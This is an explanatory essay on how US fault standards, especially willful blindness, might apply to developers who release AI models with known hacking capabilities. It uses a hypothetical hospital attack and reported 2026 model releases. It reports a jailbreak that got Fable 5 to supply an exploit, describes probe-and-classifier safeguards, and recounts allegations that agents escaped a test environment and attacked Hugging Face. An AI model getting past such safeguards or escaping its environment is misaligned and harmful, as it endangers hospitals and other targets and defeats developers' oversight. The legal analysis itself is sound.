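# Willful blindness and foreseeable harm as grounds for liability when AI models with known dangerous capabilities are released

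## Releasing a capable model and the legal degrees of fault

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning demonstrated abilities that could cause serious harm. The legal debate centres on hacking, which involves finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Developers publish the test results and then release the models, usually with safeguards against misuse such as trained refusals, monitoring and account bans. US law has not settled whether what a developer learned from its tests puts it at fault when someone else uses the model to cause harm.

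Suppose a developer learns from testing that its new model can break into well-defended computer systems with little human help. The developer publishes the finding, trains the model to refuse requests for attacks, sets up monitoring and releases it. Weeks later, a criminal gets around the refusals and uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital turns ambulances away and cancels operations, and a patient who needed urgent care is harmed by the delay. The criminal is plainly liable but is probably abroad, anonymous or unable to pay. So the patient and the hospital seek compensation from the developer, which knew what the model could do and had told the public.

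Each part of this story has a real counterpart. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its forthcoming model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, and that it would release the model soon with stronger safeguards. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for the security firm Bitdefender, described a ransomware attack carried out partly by a human operator and partly by an AI agent. An October 2026 cyberattack on the University of New Mexico's health system gives an idea of the harm, whatever tools the attackers used. After the attack, the health system diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day, according to Greig's *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert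 Patients* (2026) reported that more than 30 clinics cancelled appointments.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar but easier case. A company releases a powerful system without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards, and a bad actor uses it to develop a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. According to the paper, it is plausible that existing law already makes that company liable. The hospital case is harder because the developer did test its model and add safeguards. The testing counts in the developer's favour as a form of care, but it is also evidence of what the developer knew.

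### What developers test, and how they release

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. To evaluate hacking, testers might give the model software with known flaws and count how often it produces a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Experts might also direct it to look for unknown flaws in a hardened browser or operating system. OpenAI used both methods on Astra. A poor score is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may not have found the right prompts or tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

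A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, defined in a developer's own safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. At High, the company must have safeguards against misuse in place before release. At Critical, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

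A developer can declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold without knowing that it has the capability. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced such a precaution some weeks before the firm conclusion.

The thresholds are also set for harms far larger than the hospital's. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the figures at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. Even so, a company can conclude in good faith that it has sufficiently reduced the risk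 of severe harm, as it defines the term, and still expect some hospital to lose its network for a day. A court hearing the patient's claim would ask whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable, and the harm would not need to be catastrophic.

How a developer releases a model determines how much the developer can see and undo afterwards. Under general access, the model normally runs on computers that the developer controls, and anyone with an account can use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor traffic, ban users and withdraw the model. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives the ability to withdraw a model as a reason to regard cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes. Vetted access works the same way, but only for people or organisations that the developer has checked. An open-weight release publishes the model's parameters,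 so anyone can run the model, retrain it and strip out its refusals, and nobody can recall it. A developer can also keep a model inside its own company for research, testing and writing code. This is still risky, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

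One launch can combine several kinds of release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI planned to give Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying customers within days, while restricting the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

### The ladder of fault

US law grades fault largely by what the defendant knew or wanted. The usual scheme has four levels and comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, an influential template for criminal statutes. The Supreme Court's plurality opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021) ranks the same levels in the same order. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates them with the example of a glass at a rooftop restaurant.

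| Degree of fault | State of mind | The glass |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | A diner absent-mindedly sets a glass on the ledge; someone bumps it and it hits a person below |
| Recklessness | Aware of the risk, and takes it anyway | The diner realises that the glass may well fall on someone and still puts it there |
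| Knowledge | Practically certain that the harm will follow, without aiming at it | The diner drops the glass into a crowd, sure that it will hit somebody |
| Purpose | Wants the harm | The diner throws the glass at a fan of the rival team |

Proof of a higher degree always satisfies a rule that asks for a lower one.

A developer that has published its own test results can hardly claim that it was unaware of the risk, but it can argue that the risk was small or worth taking. The American Law Institute's definition of recklessness allows for that argument. It requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable, and disregarding it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, given the purpose of the conduct and what the actor knew. The strength of the safeguards and the model's value to people who defend networks would both affect that judgement. The hospital case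 is also harder than the rooftop examples because someone other than the developer carries out the harmful act.

Negligence is the ordinary standard in tort, the civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation. It is easier to prove than the criminal version in the table. The claimant has to show a failure to take reasonable care, but not a gross one. A defendant who noticed the risk and did too little about it is also negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a hospital that never dealt with the developer could in principle sue. Courts also tend to treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. However, each state has its own tort law, and there is little case law on general-purpose AI models.

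To win punitive damages, which exist to punish the defendant, a claimant has to prove a higher degree of fault, usually recklessness or malice. The rules vary by state. California's civil code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and its definition of malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for the safety of others.

Aiding and abetting is harder still to establish. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case under an anti-terrorism statute, the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". In criminal cases, prosecutors must typically prove that the defendant took some step to help and wanted the crime to succeed, according to *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practising lawyers. Criminal aiding and abetting therefore requires purpose, the highest degree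 of fault, while the civil version requires something between knowledge and purpose.

Two prosecutions in the same guide illustrate the difference between those degrees of fault. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution ads to remove the incriminating words and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Prosecutors convicted several of its officers under a statute with a similar intent requirement. Prosecutors also charged the courier FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs, alleging that it kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like its other customers, which Just Security considers central to the outcome.

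According to Just Security, most ordinary crimes require knowledge of the facts that make the conduct criminal. The American Law Institute sets a lower default, under which recklessness is enough if a statute names no mental state. No single scheme governs federal crimes (Berris and Foster, 2024, *Components of Federal Criminal Law*), so the required mental state depends on the statute and the cases interpreting it. Some offences explicitly require only recklessness. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted Ford.

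### What exactly the developer knew

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor must prove the required state of mind separately for each material element of an offence. A claim that a developer "knew" must therefore specify which of three facts the developer knew, and each fact requires different evidence.

- The model has the capability. Evaluations supply this knowledge, and publishing them makes it hard to deny.
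- People in general will misuse the model. Tests of the model alone cannot establish this. The knowledge comes from experience with earlier models, from reports of attacks, and from the plain likelihood that a service with millions of users has some criminals among them. OpenAI lists malicious users as one of the two routes to severe cyber harm that its safeguards for Astra must cover. That concedes that misuse is possible. How likely it is to succeed depends on how well the safeguards hold.
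- A particular person is misusing the model: one account, say, is probing one hospital's network this afternoon. A developer learns this from its monitoring, from a victim's complaint or from the police.

A developer with enough users could be practically certain that somebody will misuse its model to do harm, but have no idea who. In the rooftop example, the same certainty is enough for knowledge, even though the diner who drops a glass into a crowd cannot name the victim. It is not necessarily enough for aiding and abetting, where the claimant must connect the defendant to a specific wrong by a specific wrongdoer.

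Whether a developer knows of a particular misuse depends heavily on how it released the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can check its traffic for the hospital's attacker, but one that has published the weights ordinarily has no traffic to check. When a company uses the model internally, there may be no outside user, and the activity in question is the company's own.

In the hospital case, the developer certainly knew of the capability and very probably expected some misuse, but nothing so far suggests that it knew about the attacker. In one variation, its monitoring had flagged the account a week earlier, but nobody had read the alert. In another, managers had switched the monitoring off because they suspected what it would find. The second variation raises the question of willful blindness, a rule that lets a court treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed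 it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

### Notice, and three positions on it

Notice is information that the law treats as enough to oblige someone to act or inquire. It can lead to actual knowledge, which is awareness that a fact is true. It can also support a finding of constructive knowledge, which is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have known after, for example, a complaint or an accident report.

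Repeated warnings can help show that a defendant knew of a danger, even in a murder trial. In *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security recounts, the defendant kept two large dogs. People told her that the dogs had killed livestock and advised her to muzzle and train them, and there were about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. The California Supreme Court held that second-degree murder required her to be aware that she was endangering another person's life, and the warnings were evidence that she was. Those warnings were about her two dogs and their record, and much of the disagreement over AI is about whether a developer's test report is similar to them or closer to the common knowledge that dogs bite.

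According to the Congressional Research Service, some crimes carry strict liability, meaning they require no proof of a guilty mind, because anyone who deals in explosives or toxic substances should expect goods of that nature to be regulated.

One position is that knowing about a dangerous capability puts a developer on notice that it could cause harm. On this view, a developer that finds its model can break into well-defended systems, and repeatedly releases such models without adequate protection, is negligent and eventually reckless.

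The opposing position is that a developer is at fault once it learns of a specific misuse, or deliberately avoids learning of it, and lets it continue. On this view, knowing that a model has a general capability does not give the developer notice of a particular wrong.

Others would make a developer pay for the harm its models cause regardless of what it knew, even if it took all reasonable care. The law already requires this of people who store explosives in populated areas.

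## How courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge

In the hospital case, the managers who switch off their monitoring can truthfully say they did not know about the attacker. Many crimes and some civil claims require knowledge, so without the rule on willful blindness, the managers could escape liability by deliberately not looking. The legal rule is narrower than the everyday use of "willful blindness" suggests.

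### From naval stores to the Mexican border

The rule began in England. In *Regina v. Sleep* (1861), a prosecution for possessing naval stores, the judge ruled that a jury could convict only if it found that the accused knew the goods belonged to the government or "wilfully shut his eyes to the fact". In a classic example from the English cases, an innkeeper believes that guests are gambling in his back room and arranges never to go in there.

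American courts took up the idea within a generation. The Supreme Court summarized the history in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the patent case that supplies today's leading test. In one of the earliest American statements, a federal trial judge told a jury in 1882 that a person may not close his eyes to all sources of information and then plead ignorance. In 1899 the Supreme Court said that a bank officer violated a statute against willfully certifying bad cheques if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had money in the bank.

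The best-known criminal case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell and a friend had driven a rented car to Mexico. They testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar, who gave his name only as Ray, offered to sell them marijuana and, when they declined, offered $100 to anyone who would drive a car back across the border. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

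Jewell said he had not known it was there. But a drug enforcement agent testified that Jewell had admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, found nothing, and assumed the border officers would find nothing either. At trial he conceded that he had noticed an odd empty space in the trunk but had not investigated it.

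Both charges required Jewell to have acted knowingly. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided his ignorance was entirely the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The jury convicted, and the appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things without being absolutely certain of them. It also worried that many couriers could honestly testify that they had never confirmed what they were carrying, and that drug traffickers would exploit this if conviction required certainty.

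The majority tried to keep the rule narrow by adopting a formula from the English scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that a court can properly find willful blindness "only where it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew". Williams warned that judges tend to forget this limit, and that any wider definition would make the doctrine indistinguishable from negligence.

Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. He objected mainly that when Congress makes knowledge an element of a crime, a court may not substitute another state of mind, even one it considers equally blameworthy. He also objected that the jury instruction did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. If the child decides to carry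 it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent unless he has reason to think it contains drugs. The instruction also did not tell the jury to acquit if Jewell actually believed the car held no drugs. Kennedy accepted that a properly instructed jury could have convicted on the same evidence.

The majority in *Jewell* and Kennedy's dissent both relied on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, which treats being "aware of a high probability" that a fact exists as knowing it, unless the person actually believes the fact does not exist. The majority read the section as support for the conviction. Kennedy read it as a definition of knowledge stricter than the jury instruction. The drafters' commentary, which the Ninth Circuit reproduced, limits the section to existing facts. That limit matters a good deal for AI because it excludes the results of the defendant's conduct, which still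 lie in the future when he acts.

### The test in *Global-Tech*

The Supreme Court first endorsed a general test for willful blindness in 2011, in a patent dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French manufacturer, had patented a fryer whose outer surface stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, won an order to supply fryers to the American brand Sunbeam. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Then it hired a lawyer to check whether its product would infringe any US patent, without telling him that the design was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product, and Pentalpha began selling it.

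SEB sued Pentalpha under a statute that makes liable anyone who "actively induces infringement of a patent." The Supreme Court held that a defendant must know that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of SEB's patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued Sunbeam. The Court still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, because the jury could have found that the company had willfully blinded itself.

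Under the Court's test, the defendant must personally believe that the fact is highly probable, whatever a reasonable person would have thought, and must take "deliberate actions" to avoid learning it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" of a patent. The justices rejected that standard because a known risk is less than a high probability, and because a company can disregard a risk without trying to avoid the truth.

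Willful blindness requires more than negligence or recklessness, as the fryer case illustrates. A negligent manufacturer would not have thought about patents when a careful one would have, and a reckless manufacturer would have recognised a substantial risk of a patent and sold the fryers anyway. On the jury's view of the evidence, Pentalpha thought a patent very likely and kept its own lawyer from finding it. The company had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was selling well. Its chief executive, John Sham, held numerous US patents himself and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court could see no motive for withholding information from the lawyer other than to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability".

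The *Model Penal Code* and *Global-Tech* lead to different results in some cases, although the Court described the Code's section as an attempt to state the same doctrine.

| | *Model Penal Code*, section 2.02(7) | *Global-Tech* |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the fact | Aware of a high probability | Subjectively believes there is a high probability |
| Avoidance | None needed | Deliberate actions to avoid learning the fact |
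| Honest belief that the fact is untrue | Defeats knowledge | Not part of the stated test |

Under the Model Penal Code, someone who thinks a fact highly probable counts as knowing it, even if they did nothing to avoid confirming it. Under *Global-Tech*, that person is at most reckless unless the prosecutor or claimant can also show that they acted to avoid confirming it. Partly for this reason, *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) calls it highly misleading to describe the Code's section as a version of willful blindness.

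Kennedy dissented again, this time alone. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote. He argued that the Court did not need the doctrine here because a jury could treat Pentalpha's evasions as evidence that it actually knew. He also objected that the Court seemed to endorse the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, in a patent case where criminal defence lawyers had filed no arguments. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) likewise concluded that the Court had for the first time accepted willful blindness in place of actual knowledge, and that the ruling could extend to federal criminal law. Several appeals courts have since used the *Global-Tech* definition in criminal cases.

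### Why failing to ask is not enough

The Seventh Circuit gave the clearest account of what avoidance means in *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), which predates *Global-Tech*. Two men appealed their convictions over an illegal gambling ring near Chicago. One of them, Nicholas Janis, part-owned a house that the ring rented and used as a "wireroom", where its staff took sports bets by telephone. Janis was a gambler himself. He knew the head of the ring and the bookmaker who arranged the rental, and the rent often came from a man he knew to be the head's aide.

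The trial judge gave the jury what American lawyers call an ostrich instruction, which allowed the jurors to conclude that Janis acted knowingly if he strongly suspected that things were not what they seemed but shut his eyes for fear of what he would learn. The jury convicted him. On appeal, the government pointed out that the house stood a short way down a side street from Janis's route to work, and that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on but never did.

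Judge Richard Posner, writing for the court, held that this was not willful blindness because Janis, though incurious, had done nothing to keep himself from learning the truth. The result would have been different if the house had stood on his usual road and he had changed his route for fear of what he might see. Posner contrasted Janis with a drug dealer in an earlier case who had acted to keep himself ignorant, staying away from some deliveries and pretending to be busy under the hood of his car at others.

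The government had come close to arguing that Janis was guilty if a reasonable landlord would have inquired and discovered the gambling. The Seventh Circuit also rejected that argument, because someone who aids and abets a crime must know that he is assisting it: "Aider and abettor liability is not negligence liability." The jury had to decide whether Janis knew what his tenants were doing, and the ostrich instruction had distracted it from that question. The court sent his case back for a new trial.

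Posner left one gap by allowing that avoidance can be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a man who must have believed that the Scotch he was dealing in was stolen and resolutely refused to find out for sure. It is hard to see how a jury could tell an effort of will from ordinary incuriosity, since neither leaves an outward trace.

### Objections and replies

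The central objection is still Kennedy's complaint that the doctrine convicts people who lack the knowledge a statute requires. Robbins (1990) argued in *The Ostrich Instruction* that judges who accept a lesser mental state in place of knowledge take over the legislature's job of defining crimes, and also rejected the *Model Penal Code* definition as a solution. The Heritage Foundation's *The Supreme Court's Willful Blindness Doctrine Opens the Door* drew on Kennedy's dissents to warn of wrongful convictions.

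One reply is that the objection is circular. The Ninth Circuit majority in *Jewell* said the question was what "knowingly" means. If the word covers someone who thinks a fact highly probable and avoids confirming it, the majority reasoned, then the jury has found everything the statute requires. That reply fits the Model Penal Code, which defines knowledge that way, but it is less convincing as a defence of *Global-Tech*, where the Supreme Court described a willfully blind defendant as one who "can almost be said" to have known.

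The more common argument for treating willful blindness as knowledge is that willfully blind people deserve the same punishment as people who know. Simons describes the willfully blind defendant as someone who consciously runs a risk, as any reckless person does, and also has a culpable reason for not resolving the doubt. Another version of the argument asks what the defendant would have done with full knowledge. If Jewell would have driven the car across the border anyway, his ignorance does little to reduce his blame. Alexander Sarch defends a restrained form of the equal-culpability argument in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019).

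A person who deliberately stays ignorant is not always as blameworthy as one who knows. Simons reports the philosopher Deborah Hellman's example of a lawyer who doubts a client's planned testimony but, out of professional duty, does not investigate. In an example from Sarch that is closer to AI, a drug manufacturer declines to study a risk to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of an immediate and substantial benefit. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, and the manufacturer is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing it will severely harm a few people.

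Even where two people are equally to blame, that explains only why a legislature might want to punish them alike, not why a court may do so when the statute says "knowingly". Simons finds the assumption that a court may do so largely unexamined, and sets the question aside. Gilchrist avoids the problem in *Willful Blindness as Mere Evidence* by proposing that courts treat avoidance as evidence from which a jury may infer actual knowledge. Jewell's remark about something illegal in the car would still count heavily against him, but the jury would have to find that he knew. This seems the neatest of the replies, though it would let off a defendant who the jury believed had suspected the truth and avoided finding out, but was truly unsure.

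A separate objection is that the test varies from court to court, above all on whether the defendant must have taken deliberate steps to avoid the truth. After reading hundreds of recent cases, Simons found that the Ninth Circuit does not actually require proof of avoidance. The Seventh Circuit accepted purely mental avoidance for years but became sceptical of it in *United States v. Macias* (2015), where the judge who had coined the phrase about cutting off one's curiosity "pleads guilty" to having used it. *Macias* still left some room to count a failure to ask questions as avoidance, where that failure is unnatural or violates a duty.

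The other elements are just as unsettled. Judges almost never tell juries how high a "high probability" is. Simons thinks the drafters of the Code meant more than 50%, but a juror could settle on 20% or 40%. Some appeals courts also appear to require that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to escape prosecution, while *Global-Tech* does not formally require any motive. In experiments, people asked to apply the Code's categories could not reliably tell knowing conduct from reckless conduct, and willful blindness lies on the boundary between the two. When appeals courts find mistakes in a jury instruction, they almost never overturn the conviction.

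Simons concludes that courts should narrow the doctrine, for instance by requiring a highly culpable reason for not investigating, or, preferably, stop using it until research shows that jurors can apply it fairly. He concedes that all terms for mental states are vague, and that without the doctrine courts might quietly stretch the word "knowledge" instead. Some scholars think the law is too narrow. *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, also by Sarch, argues that if equal blame justifies the doctrine, some reckless ignorance should count as knowledge too. It focuses on lawyers and accountants who let themselves remain ignorant of their clients' fraud without consciously trying to. Under that approach, Janis's failure to look might have counted as knowledge if it was reckless and blameworthy enough. US courts have not gone that far, at least openly.

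### Which facts it can reach for an AI developer

Willful blindness substitutes for proof of actual knowledge, so courts don't need the doctrine when they have that proof. The Supreme Court made this point twice in *Global-Tech*. Pentalpha plainly knew that its customers were selling the fryers in the United States, so the Court did not need to ask whether it had been willfully blind to those sales. The Court also had not needed the doctrine in its earlier case involving the file-sharing company Grokster, because ample evidence showed that Grokster was fully aware of what people did with its software.

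A developer that has tested its model, found that it can break into well-defended systems and published the result actually knows about that capability, and its own report proves it. Calling the company "willfully blind to the dangers of its model" confuses willful blindness with actual knowledge. Some courts would even refuse to give a jury the willful blindness (or "ostrich") instruction if the evidence pointed only to actual knowledge, a practice that Simons criticises. The real dispute is whether knowing about the capability amounts to knowing anything else.

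Willful blindness is a way to prove knowledge when a claim or offence requires it, so no one can sue or prosecute a developer for willful blindness alone. The patient harmed by the hospital attack would most naturally sue for negligence, which depends on what the developer should have known. In product liability, courts have charged sellers "with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal", to quote a decision that *Operational Agency* (2026) applies to AI. A claimant with either claim would gain nothing by trying to prove deliberate avoidance, which is much harder. The doctrine is useful when a criminal statute requires that the defendant acted "knowingly", or in a civil claim for aiding and abetting, for which *Taamneh* also requires culpable participation. State law may also be less receptive to the doctrine. Simons found fewer state decisions endorsing it, and North Carolina rejects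 it.

The distinction between existing facts and future results further limits willful blindness. On the day of release, "criminals will use this model against hospitals" is a prediction. The Code's drafters did not want willful blindness to count as knowledge of future results, and according to Simons, courts have not applied it to them. For harm that has yet to happen, the law relies on recklessness and, in murder cases, on extreme indifference to life. Willful blindness therefore applies only to present facts that a developer might prefer not to confirm.

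Suppose a developer knows that its model can exploit browsers. A researcher predicts that the model can also take over hospital equipment and proposes a test, but an executive forbids the test so that the company can keep saying it has no evidence. That comes close to Pentalpha's treatment of its lawyer. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which applies *Jewell* and *Global-Tech* to companies, gives a similar example from finance, in which a firm orders staff not to run a feasible check and later turns out to have processed transactions that breached sanctions. The paper says the order would arguably be evidence of willful blindness.

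Belief would be harder to prove. Without a test, the executive must already have thought the capability highly probable, perhaps because of partial results or what a related model could do. When OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it cannot rule that out, the precaution does not prove that OpenAI believes the model has the capability. Taking that precaution is also the opposite of avoiding knowledge. A company that skips a test because of cost, or because nobody thought of it, is at worst negligent or reckless. A company that skips a test to get a defensive tool to hospitals sooner has an excuse something like the drug manufacturer's.

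Suppose an outside researcher tells a developer that he can reliably get round its model's refusals. If the developer reproduces the trick, it has actual knowledge. If it leaves the report in a queue, it has been slow and perhaps careless. A manager would be willfully blind if she found the report credible but told the team not to try to reproduce it, so that the company could keep describing the safeguard as effective. The choice of test could decide the case. The Model Penal Code would treat her as knowing the safeguard had failed once she thought that very probable, while *Global-Tech* also requires a deliberate step to avoid confirming it, which here is her instruction to the team.

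The two variations on the hospital case fall on either side of Posner's line between failing to investigate and acting to avoid knowledge. A developer whose staff never read an alert about misuse is like Janis, who did not drive down the side street. Managers who switched off the monitoring because they suspected what it would find are like a landlord who changes his route to work. Even then, the managers must have believed the relevant fact was highly probable. If the claim requires knowledge of a particular attacker's account, a general expectation of misuse may not be enough.

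The same problem arises when a product's design leaves its maker unable to see what users do. In *In re Aimster* (2003), the operators of a file-sharing service argued that their technology gave them no way to monitor the files people swapped. The appeals court called this willful blindness and refused to accept it as a defence. An open-weight release also leaves the developer unable to see most uses. But courts appear to require that a defendant acted in order to stay ignorant, and a developer may publish weights for other reasons, such as research or wider access. Evidence that the developer chose an open-weight release to avoid learning of misuse would help meet that requirement.

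California's suit against OpenAI combines allegations of actual knowledge with allegations of missed or ignored warnings, although it concerns internal use and not release. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges actual knowledge, saying that OpenAI was testing models "it knew to be dangerous". It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment. Removing a safeguard takes away a restraint on the model, but not necessarily a source of information. Missing a sign suggests negligence, and ignoring one may be reckless. To establish willful blindness, California would need evidence that people at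 OpenAI thought an escape was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it.

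## What developers knew when they released models that can hack

Most of the evidence about what developers knew comes from the developers themselves. The large companies publish a system card, a report on test results and safeguards, with each major model, and they post warnings between releases. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every company in this industry group has a published safety policy that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, though setting thresholds for them can be hard.

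### From a forecast to restricted release

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), posted on December 10, reported that scores on capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold. It also conceded that no system could be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely hurting defensive work, because attackers and defenders often use the same techniques.

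OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main change was that models could work for longer without help, which made brute-force attacks possible (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*). "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily," he said.

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, the safeguards for that level began with GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI extended them in March to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model to have them.

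Anthropic was one of two developers that held models back in April. It unveiled Claude Mythos but said it could not share the model with the public because hackers could use it to find ways into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that month and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

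A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI also restricted a model, limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors and researchers. OpenAI had given that model fewer guardrails than the standard GPT-5.4 so that it would help with security work, whereas Anthropic was worried about the abilities of its main new model, Mythos. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reported that experts expected other models to match Mythos in time, including open-weight models, which tend to catch up within months. If so, restricting a model gives defenders a head start of uncertain length.

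### Mythos with safeguards

The head start Anthropic gave defenders lasted about two months. In June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with added safeguards. Mythos 5 is an upgrade of the model Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic said at the launch that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

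The safeguards first use a probe to screen the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Anything the probe flags goes to a classifier, a small AI system trained to recognise harmful exchanges, for a final decision. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic's assessment that breaking these safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8 still has impressive hacking abilities, although Anthropic had found it "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview".

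Within days, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. The US government responded with export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them worldwide. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 19 days, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, and that a new classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called them "extraordinarily strong".

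Anthropic released the next upgrade, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on September 1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. It kept the classifiers cautious enough to block some harmless work, but now let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. In tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5. The first result covers harmful requests of every kind, so it is weak evidence about hacking in particular.

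### Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra had Critical capability, and it released the model on September 3.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On that set, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported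 flaws.

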